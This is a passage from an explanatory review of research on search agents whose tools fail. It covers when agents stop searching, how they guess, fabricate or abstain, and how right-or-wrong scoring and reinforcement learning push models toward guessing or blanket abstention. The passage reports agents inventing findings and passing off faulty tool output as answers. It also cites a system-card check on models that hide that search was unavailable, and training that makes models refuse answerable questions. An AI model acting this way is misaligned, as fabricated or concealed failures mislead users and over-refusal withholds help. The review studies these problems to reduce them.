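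Average success rose by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points in the open models and by 9.7 in Haiku. Most of the gain came from questions on which every search failed, where Haiku rose from 0% to 38.0% and Qwen3-32B from 2.7% to 26.7%. When the agents had sixteen actions instead of eight, they answered at the same point as before. On questions where the tool recovered or never failed, tests ruled out a loss of more than five points in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the two exceptions were both for Qwen3-8B.

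The timing of the judgments contributed to the gain. When the researchers gave the harness random "useless" signals at the same rate as the agent's, success was 1.1 to 2.9 points lower. A simple program that marked a result useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgments.

The rule adds three to five judgment calls per question. The harness can avoid nearly all of them by looking for judgments in the agent's written thoughts instead. With this change, success stayed within about one point of the original rule's for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models.

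The researchers wrote down their predictions before repeating the main comparisons on 300 new questions, and all nineteen tests came out as predicted. They kept the written predictions themselves instead of depositing them with an outside registry.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and reasoning modes

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being told to. When every search failed, it answered 69 of 100 questions. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result onward. This comparison is cruder than one based on Sonnet's judgments, most of which were not saved.

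The improvement was only partial. In a separate run, the enforced rule intervened on 65 of those 100 questions. Without the rule, Sonnet had run out of actions on 29 of the 65. The rule raised Sonnet's success rate with a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across the six patterns was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably have the same effect. When every search failed, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But when the search tool recovered after two failures, the reasoning mode answered 47% of questions before seeing a genuine result. Training a model to search didn't solve the problem either. Search-R1 answered some questions after one or two searches but used its whole search budget on 45%, and its chance of answering at each step didn't rise as failures accumulated.

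### When it is reasonable to continue

In most of these conditions, searching carried no penalty, so continuing wasn't in itself a mistake. Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent can wait until its last action to answer without lowering its success rate, as long as calls carry no penalty and it knows the deadline.

The condition with a price is therefore a fairer test. In that condition, an analysis of four failure patterns found that the smaller models scored 0.07 to 0.17 points per question below the best simple stopping policy, which the researchers chose afterwards using the same data. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a paper on a benchmark that separates errors of perception from errors of action, argues that a fair reference policy must have the same information as the agent. By that standard, the gap overstates how much the agents could have gained by acting on what they knew.

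The agents also didn't know how often a broken tool recovers. In the main experiment, the tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all, and the researchers chose the threshold of five using practice questions with the same recovery patterns. When they let the tool recover after five failures, the enforced rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. Agents that ignored their own judgments were right to keep going in that setting.

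Another experiment suggests that some agents can act on these judgments but avoid answering without evidence. The researchers gave agents a backup search tool that always worked but was described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, usually after the first useless result. Its success rate was 59.7%, compared with 2.7% without the backup. Qwen3-8B had switched by then on 73% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%.

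"Knows but doesn't act" is too broad a description of the two Qwen3 models. They readily left a bad source when they could search elsewhere, but rarely when the only alternative was to answer from memory. A user who wants a sourced answer might want them to behave this way. The lack of another place to search is a weaker explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly stayed with the broken tool even when a better one was available.

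### Leaving a source is different from abstaining

In this study, stopping always meant submitting an answer, and many of the successes after a failed search were correct answers from memory.

In the fact-checking part of the study, agents had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted each of 292 claims, so a random guess would be right half the time. When every search failed, the enforced rule raised the smaller models' success rates from 1–13% to 49–66%. Much of that improvement could come from agents guessing instead of returning nothing when they had seen no relevant evidence.

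The rule would save three searches on the cork question but would still require an answer, so the agent could give a limit for a standard that was never issued.

Other evidence suggests that completing a task and declining one are separate skills. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have carried out but abstained on only 43.6% of those it should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at completing tasks.

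### Knowing and acting in other tool decisions

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap at an earlier point, when a model decides whether to use a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, they gave four small models arithmetic problems and factual questions. They ran each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as unnecessary for a model only if all ten answers were correct. Then they gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it used the tool. The models either used a tool they didn't need or failed to use one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

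To find where the errors arose, the study trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether it would call the tool. In the last layers, just before the model produces its first word, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated patterns of activation. In most of the wrong decisions, the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed, but the model called it when it wasn't needed or didn't call it when it was.

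Cheng and colleagues interpret the first probe as showing what the model believes, which is a strong interpretation because they trained the probe to predict the true need. The more accurate such a probe is, the more errors will appear to arise after the belief has formed. The result does show that the model contains information it could have used. When the researchers used the probe to force or block tool calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. As with the enforced rule, a program outside the model produced the improvement by acting on the model's own information.

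Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models directly. For each of 1,076 tasks, a model first named the tools the task required without being able to use them. In a separate run it could use whatever it liked. If *T* is the set of tools the task requires and *X* is the set the model named or used, the score is

*J*(*X*, *T*) = |*X* ∩ *T*| / |*X* ∪ *T*|

If a task requires one tool and the model uses that tool and one other, the score is 1/2. If a task requires no tools, the score is 1 when the model uses none and 0 otherwise.

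A model's statement about what tools it needs can be more or less accurate than its behaviour. On tasks that required no tools, GPT-5 correctly answered that none were needed 94.2% of the time but used none only 58.5% of the time. GPT-4o answered correctly on just 24.4% of these tasks but used no tools on 46.5%. On tasks that did require tools, Qwen3-235B scored 98.7% for naming them and 57.3% for using them. The gap nearly disappeared in its reasoning version, which scored over 97% for both, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, still had a gap of 43 points.

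Neither study followed an agent through a series of failed searches. The two studies make it more plausible that an agent can fail to act on its own judgment, but they don't show that the same mechanism keeps an agent searching.

### Does an agent's own query distort its judgment?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that the problem is the agent's judgment, which becomes less objective about search results when the agent wrote the query. They call this "inertia bias".

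The test includes 245 questions for which three people agreed that the summaries Google returned were clearly irrelevant, so the right next step was to search again rather than open a page. Each model received the same summaries in two ways, once as the result of its own search and once as reference material with no sign that it had searched. The table shows how often each model chose to search again.

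| Model | Shown as its own search (%) | Shown as reference material (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1 | 41.2 |

The effect is large and has the same direction in all six models. It also appeared on 209 questions where one of the pages was worth opening. On those questions, the models did better when the search was their own. GPT-4.1, for example, chose correctly 97.6% of the time instead of 85.7%. Seeing its own query made a model more likely to open a page, whether or not the page was worth opening.

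But the test records only the next action, so it can't show whether the judgment changed. A model might recognise that the summaries are irrelevant and open a page anyway, because opening a page is the usual step after a search. An appendix to *From Inertia to Objectivity* describes agents that keep selecting pages they have already recognised as irrelevant, which looks more like a failure to act on a correct judgment.

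The experiment with the broken search tool also counts against distorted judgment as the main cause. Those agents could see their own queries when they judged the results, and still recognised nearly all the failing ones as useless. However, the replacement paragraphs came from unrelated questions, and a misleading Google summary may allow more bias. Asking models for a one-word judgment under both presentations and recording their next action would help separate the two explanations.

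Removing this bias would save an agent from reading irrelevant pages, but it wouldn't help the agent decide when to stop. In the test, the right response to irrelevant results was always to search again. An agent that learned to do this perfectly would dismiss the shop pages for cork tiles at once and search again for NSB 4417-3.

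## How runs end: guesses, answers from memory, invented findings and empty answers

After eight failed searches for NSB 4417-3, the agent has one turn left. What the user receives depends on the model, how the harness ends the run, and which replies the harness accepts.

### Four replies about the missing standard

The best reply would say that eight searches found Parts 1 and 2 but no trace of Part 3. The table shows four worse endings, all invented for this example.

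| Ending | Reply | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from the results | "0.10 milligrams per cubic metre" | Nothing shows that this is the limit for laminate, unless the agent links to Part 2 and the user checks |
| Answer from memory | "0.12 milligrams per cubic metre" | There is no source to check, and the model may be recalling a different standard |
| Invented finding | "I found NSB 4417-3, which sets a limit of 0.08 milligrams" | The standard seems to exist, and the agent seems to have read it |
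| Empty answer | No text | Something went wrong, but the user can't tell what |

A user who sees only a number can't tell whether the agent guessed it or remembered it. Guesses, answers from memory and invented findings all imply that NSB 4417-3 exists, but the agent claims to have seen it only when it invents a finding, as Search-R1 did when it reported facts that no search had returned. An empty answer gives the user no reason to doubt the brochure, so they may run the same search again.

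### How the end of the run shapes the reply

The answer format can encourage guessing, as can the wording of a forced final turn. If a program accepts only a number, the agent has nowhere to write that the standard may not exist. A program that reads only the last line discards any explanation above it.

Empty answers often come from a run that stops too early. In *HopRefusalBench*, the harness ended a run after eight searches without giving the model a final turn, and Avilla's agent ran out of money before it wrote anything. A limit on response length can also cut a model off while it is still reasoning. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models difficult questions without search tools and capped each response at 16,384 tokens. When Qwen3.5 had no evidence, 11.0% of its responses contained no usable answer, mostly because they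 reached the cap, compared with 0.4% when it had documents containing the answer.

A full context window was a much rarer problem in that experiment, causing 8 failures in 26,665 responses. But the researchers had limited the documents to about 3,000 words, and a long search run can collect far more.

### A final turn that returns nothing

The user may get no response even when the agent is forced to take a final turn. Pagadala and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron as search agents on about 25 questions under several conditions. If an agent hadn't answered after 20 rounds of tool use, the harness removed its tools and prompted it for a final answer.

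Nemotron ended 118 of its 203 completed runs without an answer the scoring program could read. Of those endings, 92 were empty, and another 23 had the answer line in bold type, which the program didn't accept. Qwen3.5 had no readable answer in 50 of 199 runs. Of those, 31 ended in text that repeated itself, and none had an empty ending.

Missing evidence can't fully explain Nemotron's empty answers. In one condition, the agent's context contained passages with the answer before it started. In 19 of 51 of these runs, Nemotron still searched until it reached its limit, then returned no text when asked to answer. It could usually use the passages, because it had answered 89% of the same questions correctly when given them in a separate test. The samples are small and the two models behaved very differently, so Nemotron's rate is weak evidence about other agents. Still, developers can't assume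 that an agent will return an answer when asked for one.

### Answering from the best unfinished path

Some systems deliberately turn an unfinished search into an answer. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, called Budget-Aware Value Tree Search, explores several search paths that branch like a tree. After each step, the model estimates how much that step has added, and the harness updates the value of the path:

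new value = old value + estimated progress

The harness keeps each path's value within a fixed range. If the value reaches a threshold, the model writes an answer. If the budget runs out before any path produces an answer, the harness picks the unfinished path with the highest value and instructs the model to answer using only the information gathered on that path.

The paper's stated reason is to guarantee a valid output under strict limits and "prevent catastrophic failure". This makes sense for its four test sets, which grade a reply by how closely it matches a reference answer, so an empty reply scores zero.

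Choosing the highest-valued path when the budget runs out works badly if the source doesn't exist, because the highest value only means that the other paths were worse. Suppose that every path for the cork question starts at 0.1 and that the threshold for answering is 0.8. Opening Part 2 adds 0.4, because it belongs to the right series, and the shop pages add nothing. When the budget runs out, the harness picks the path through Part 2, with a value of 0.5, and the model will probably answer 0.10 milligrams. At any earlier point, 0.5 would have been too low for an answer.

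The paper also proves that the method will very probably reach the threshold if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that there is at least one path on which every step makes some minimum amount of progress, and such a path may not exist when no document can answer the question.

### What a model reports after its tool fails

A model can guess even when the harness lets it report a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* measures how often this happens when the model can't answer from memory. Its 1,024 questions are about exact values in fictional systems, such as an account balance or a stock count. The model must call a tool on its first turn, may call it again on the next two, and can't call it after that. The tool returns the same unusable result every time.

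The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a larger model from the same family classified its replies. The main measure is the "dishonest rate", which combines fabricated values with refusals that give a false reason. On the 688 questions within the tool's stated purpose, the rate was 14.1% when the prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 10.2% without that instruction.

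The next table breaks down the 14.1% by type of failure, with 86 questions for each.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3 |
| The value replaced by garbled text | ok | 23.3 |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6 |
| A response without the requested field | ok | 14.0 |
| No data | ok | 8.1 |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |
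| A server error | error | 0.0 |
| A timeout | error | 0.0 |

None of the 172 replies was dishonest when the tool reported an error. When it reported success, the model had to work out from the contents that something was wrong, and it often didn't.

The highest rates may overstate the harm to users. The study counts a reply as a fabrication if it passes on unusable content as the answer, for example by giving an account balance of "#Zx!!". A user would notice that more easily than an invented balance, but the rate combines the two. The case closest to an empty search, "no data", had a fabrication rate of 8.1%. The study doesn't test a result like the one in Part 2, which contains a valid number for a different product.

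The model also hardly ever gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. Only one of 5,111 replies did so.

Developers' prompts may contribute to the problem. The researchers examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. The dishonest rate was 24.7% with the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, although that test used a different procedure.

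The best remedy, an instruction to write a status line of "OK" or "FAILED" before the answer, cut the dishonest rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Two instructions to check the result, which gave the model no failure status to report, cut the rate only to 4.5% and 6.5%. This suggests that the model needed an acceptable alternative to answering as well as a reminder to check. The status line worked less well with CrewAI's prompt, where it cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on subject areas reserved for the final test.

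Every tool call in this benchmark failed, so the results don't show how often the status line would lead a model to reject a good result. The line also doesn't guarantee an honest explanation, since some replies correctly reported "FAILED" and then gave a false reason.

### Do agents fabricate because they are stuck?

One possible explanation for fabricated answers is that an agent uses up its budget retrying a failing tool and then invents something. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) looked for this pattern in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, using 30 tasks that involved files, databases and a local web server. In each run, they introduced one of nine kinds of tool failure but left the agent another way to reach the right answer.

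Four agents gave the correct answer in 45.6% of 2,100 runs and a fabricated one in 17.3%. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

When a call kept visibly failing, agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs where they retried it three or more times and 20.7% of runs where they retried it at most once. This counts against the idea that agents fabricate because they are stuck. But it doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because the kind of failure affects both how often agents retry and how often they fabricate. When a tool denied access outright, agents retried more, and the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often they retried.

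A further experiment gives better evidence of the cause, because the researchers made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it explicitly said that the data was unavailable. Compared with partial data, the explicit message lowered DeepSeek-V4's rate from 25% to 0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 37% to 33%. An error message therefore reduces fabrication but doesn't reliably eliminate it, although it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

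Kaynar and colleagues call the main problem "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data without detecting the fault. This would explain why telling agents never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data, where the rate was 38% before and 40% after. The instruction wouldn't stop an agent from mistaking the limit in Part 2 for the limit on cork, because the agent wouldn't identify that as fabrication.

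The researchers also added a monitoring system, which lowered the overall fabrication rate to 10.8%. One check rejects an answer if none of the answer's main figures appears in any tool output. In the cork example, this check would catch the remembered 0.12 milligrams and the invented 0.08 but accept 0.10, because that number appears in Part 2.

### When the conversation already contains an answer

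By its final turn, an agent may have committed to an answer, or the user may have suggested one. Pagadala and colleagues tested how this affects abstention. In part of their experiment without search tools, they gave models documents on the right topic that didn't contain the reference answer, much like Part 2 in the cork example. They had already recorded a wrong answer that each model gave without any evidence, and they put it into the conversation either as the model's own confident statement or as a claim that a confident user asked the model to confirm.

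A confident wrong answer earlier in the conversation lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points and gpt-oss's by 6.7, compared with no earlier answer. Of the 383 questions Gemma abstained on without the earlier answer, it still abstained on 190 when the answer was present and repeated the wrong answer on 160. An agent that states a limit after its first search may therefore be less likely to abstain after its eighth.

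With the insistent user, some models instead abstained more often. The abstention rate rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 in Qwen3.5, but barely changed in Gemma. Nemotron almost never abstained in any condition.

The two conditions differ in wording as well as speaker, and only the user asks for confirmation. Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't separate these effects, so the results don't establish that models trust their own earlier answers and resist pressure from users. A reply such as "I can't confirm that" counts as abstention, but the same model might have guessed if the user had asked an open question.

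Abstaining more often wasn't always an improvement either. When the documents did contain the answer, the insistent user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3% and lowered its accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%.

### OpenAI's test with an unavailable search tool

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "Broken Search Tool" test, in which a model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the model's final message fails to mention that it couldn't search.

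At maximum reasoning effort, the failure rate was 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave Astra simulated time budgets of four minutes to a year, its rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3% and did not rise steadily with the budget. The size of Astra's improvement over Sol is less certain, because the maximum-effort rates imply that Sol failed almost 50 times as often, while the card's main text gives the difference as 10 times. OpenAI probably revised the test in between.

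Sol's 77.8% here isn't directly comparable with its results in the record-counting experiment by Dip and colleagues, where it usually heeded a warning, because OpenAI's test measures whether the model discloses the problem. A model can fail the test by answering correctly from memory without mentioning the search tool, or pass it by admitting that it couldn't search and then giving a wrong answer. The test is also easier than the cork question in one respect, because a tool that doesn't work at all is easier to recognise than one that returns Part 2.

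OpenAI ran the test without the instructions its products include to discourage this kind of deception, so users of those products may see lower rates.

Earlier system cards covered related behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a set of checks for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeated these checks on conversations based on real use and added others, including one for models using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

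### Where empty answers disappear in the results

Studies often combine empty answers with other outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues classify a run with no answer as an "honest failure". Llama-3.1-8B had an honest-failure rate of 55.2%, but some of those runs may have told the user nothing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* includes runs without text in its total, which lowers the dishonest rate.

Other results give only the rates of right and wrong answers. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its ChatGPT agent scored 94.3% for accuracy and 4.3% for hallucination on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. If both rates cover all the questions, the remaining 1.4% could be abstentions, empty answers or both.

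*HopRefusalBench* is an exception because it separately counts runs that used all their searches without responding. Pagadala and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, abstentions and unfinished runs separately, each as a share of all runs. Developers need this distinction because an abstention on the cork question may be the right result, while an empty answer means something in the model or the harness needs fixing.

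## How scoring and training decide between guessing and abstaining

Whether an agent guesses or abstains on its last turn depends partly on how its developers scored it during training. Many training methods and most benchmarks mark each reply as right or wrong, so an agent with no evidence scores best by guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If a guess is right with probability *q*, its expected score is

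*q* · 1 + (1 − *q*) · 0 = *q*

Abstaining always scores 0, so a guess is better whenever it has any chance of being right and is never worse.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, and "I don't know" gets no credit, guessing has a better expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. They add that search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores best when a search fails to produce a confident answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still place "I don't know" below a reply that contains invented facts.

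No number can be the right limit for NSB 4417-3, so a guess on the cork question earns 0, the same as abstaining. But the agent doesn't know that, and even after eight failed searches a guess can still seem possibly right. An agent that has learned to guess whenever it might be right will also guess here.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and scoring replies to match. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score of an answer is then

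*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above 0 when *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*. The agent should therefore answer only if its confidence is above the threshold.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess that is right 20% of the time has an expected score of +0.2 under right-or-wrong scoring. With the penalty, its expected score is 0.2 · 1 − 0.8 · 3 = −2.2, so the agent should abstain. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0 the penalty is zero, which is the same as right-or-wrong scoring.

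Developers can also pay for abstention instead of charging for errors. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general formula, which he credits to Chow (1970):

threshold = (abstention − wrong) / (right − wrong)

Each word stands for the points that outcome earns. Awarding 0.75 points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the same threshold as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. The two schemes differ when each search also loses points. Right and wrong answers are 4 points apart under the penalty instead of 1, so the same deduction per search discourages searching much less.

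The rule also applies to claims that a source does not exist. "I could not find NSB 4417-3" is an abstention, but "NSB 4417-3 does not exist" is an answer, and it can be wrong. Eight failed searches of a half-complete index can support only 46% confidence that the source does not exist, which is too low to make that claim with a threshold of 0.75. The board's own catalogue can support 99% confidence, which is enough.

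### Adding a price for each search

The deduction for each search affects when the agent stops searching, and the penalty affects what it does then. To see how they combine, suppose again that a findable document exists with probability 0.7, that each search has an even chance of finding it, and that the agent may search up to eight times. A guess would be right 20% of the time, whatever the searches return. The table shows the agent's best policy if every search fails, along with the policy's expected score.

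| | Searches are free | Each search costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | Search eight times, then guess (+0.20) | Stop after five failures, then guess (−0.05) |
| Wrong answers cost 3 | Search eight times, then abstain (0) | Stop after five failures, then abstain (−0.25) |

If scoring deducts points for each search but not for wrong answers, the agent searches less but still guesses. If it deducts points only for wrong answers, the agent abstains instead of guessing, but it still searches to the limit because another search can only help. The agent stops early and abstains only when scoring deducts points for both.

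The penalty can also lengthen the search slightly. If each search subtracts 0.06 from the score instead of 0.05, an agent that can guess without penalty should stop after four failed searches, while one that faces the penalty should stop after five.

Real agents only partly follow these incentives. In the experiment with the broken search tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much as the top-right cell predicts when it was told a price per call. But when Qwen3-32B guessed after a single free search in the Wikipedia experiment, it guessed too early for any of the four combinations.

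Stating the payoffs in the prompt may not be enough to change this. *I-CALM* (2026) told GPT-5 mini different payoffs before asking it questions from PopQA, which contains factual questions about people and things of varying fame. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the model should have answered only when it was over 70% confident, yet 41.8% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points raised this threshold above 99%, but 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. The model responded more to the reward for abstaining. When that reward was 40 points, the model should not have answered at all, but it still gave answers, and 28.5% of them were wrong.

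### How training turns a score into a habit

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same question.

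Suppose a model attempts one question eight times. It abstains three times and guesses five times, and one guess is right. The table shows how far each outcome's score is above or below the average.

| Outcome | Attempts | Right-or-wrong scoring | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +0.875 | +2.375 |
| Wrong guess | 4 | −0.125 | −1.625 |
| Abstention | 3 | −0.125 | +1.375 |

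Under right-or-wrong scoring, training discourages abstaining as strongly as answering wrongly, and it reinforces only lucky guesses. With the penalty for wrong answers, the five guesses average −2.2 points and the abstentions average 0, so the model learns to abstain on questions like this one.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how right-or-wrong scoring affects abstention. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's exact-match recipe and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, but within 100 training steps its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

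But the untrained model was not especially good at recognising missing evidence. Every model in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Training seems to have removed a general willingness to abstain more than an ability to recognise missing evidence.

AbstentionBench (2025), a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that combines 20 data sets, had earlier raised a similar concern about reasoning models. According to Ravikumar, it found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects the training covered. That average came from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

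Later work supported the concern. Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call unavailable tools, although the training had involved no tools. Ravikumar thinks the models learned to always produce an answer and carried this habit into tasks where they should have declined. Results from *HopRefusalBench* suggest that newer models still often answer unanswerable questions.

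Other groups have changed the scoring. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and only 3 of the 36 models in its first report scored above zero. The FACTS leaderboard lists each model's hedging rate alongside its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues call for rescoring the main benchmarks in a later version of their paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

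### Charging for searches

Some training methods aim to reduce unnecessary searching. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images and can search the web. With balanced training data and a penalty for searching, the model searched selectively. When researchers removed either one, the model soon searched on nearly every question and earned only a slightly higher reward.

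Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, connect the price of searching to abstention. Their method, MASH, multiplies the score for a right answer by a discount for searching. In one version, the reward is

reward = correct · λ^(*m* − *n*)

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *m* is the number of searches in this attempt, and *n* is the number in the correct attempt with the fewest searches on the same question. With λ = 0.5, if one attempt was right without searching, another that was right after two searches scores 0.25. In the strict version, it scores 0.

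The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on three sets of questions. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the strict version answered 53.3% of questions correctly with 1.1 searches per question, compared with 56.3% and 3.0 searches under Search-R1's reward, which does not penalize searching. On another set that needs facts from several articles, it answered 46.2% correctly with 1.6 searches, compared with 45.4% and 3.0 searches. The penalty cut searching by about half or more with little or no loss of accuracy.

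To make the trained model abstain, the researchers removed the search tool and counted any request to search as an abstention. On Natural Questions, the strict version abstained on 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and on 19% of those it always got right. It had learned fairly well which questions it could answer, without any training examples labelled for abstention.

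This tests abstaining before a search, but a search agent also needs to abstain after searches fail. The reward gives no incentive for that, because the discount applies only to right answers and a wrong answer earns 0 whether it follows one search or five. If the model trained on the cork question, every attempt would earn 0 and it would learn nothing. Subtracting a search penalty from the score, as in the two-by-two table, would at least favour the shorter attempts.

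A large penalty can also stop a model from learning to search. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples with random numbers of searches, so that it would vary how many times it searched during reinforcement learning. Without this step, the strict version stopped searching altogether on HotpotQA, and its accuracy was only 27.0%.

### Paying for abstention

The most direct remedy is to reward abstention, but a model can then learn to abstain on everything. Gul and colleagues saw similar behavior when they replaced the search engine with a helper that returned the correct answer. Within 50 training steps, every model asked for help on every question, including those it could answer alone. They argued that asking this helper is equivalent to abstaining for a fixed reward, and predicted that training models to abstain with such a reward would fail for the same reason.

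*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) supports that prediction. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. When the model had not first been trained on examples of good searches, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of the test questions.

By the threshold formula, a reward of 0.05 should make a model abstain only when its confidence is below 5%. The reward may have had such a large effect because of how GRPO rescales scores. Standard GRPO subtracts the average score for a question from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores for that question. Yang and colleagues prove that when every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, this division cancels out the size of the penalty for wrong answers.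 For example, if six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain, the abstentions get +1.73 and the wrong answers get −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 points or 3. The same algebra applies to a reward for abstaining, so a reward of 0.05 is as strong an incentive as a reward of 1 on every question that an untrained searcher can't yet answer.

In their own tests, a penalty of 0.1 should have produced a threshold of only 9%, but it led models to abstain on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation preserved the effect of the penalty's size.

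Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had inconsistent results. Zhang and colleagues found that when 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, a model that had not been trained on the preliminary examples abstained on 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that had been trained on the examples abstained on only 1.8%. It had almost never abstained before, so it probably had few chances to learn that abstaining could earn a reward.

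Their own method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for each question. They first measure *p*, how often a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − *p*^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values favour answering. For a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, the reward is 0.80 if γ is 1 and about 0.28 if γ is 0.2. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

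With γ = 0.2 and the preliminary examples, the model answered 52.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 19.2%, compared with 55.2% and 1.2% for the model with no reward for abstaining. Wrong answers therefore fell by 15.7 percentage points and correct ones by only 2.3, a much better trade-off than Claude Opus 5.5 showed when prompted not to guess.

AWA-RL can favor guessing when a source is missing, because its reward for abstaining depends on the question and not on what the agent found in that run. The reward for abstaining is very small on questions the model usually answers correctly. With γ = 0.2, the basic reward is about 0.04 for a question it gets right 80% of the time. If the search fails in one run, any guess with more than a 4% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

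Over-abstention may also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may know less about minority cultures or subjects documented mainly in less common languages, so their method could teach it to decline questions about these topics more often.

### Tying the reward to the evidence

Other methods decide whether abstention deserves a reward by checking the evidence.

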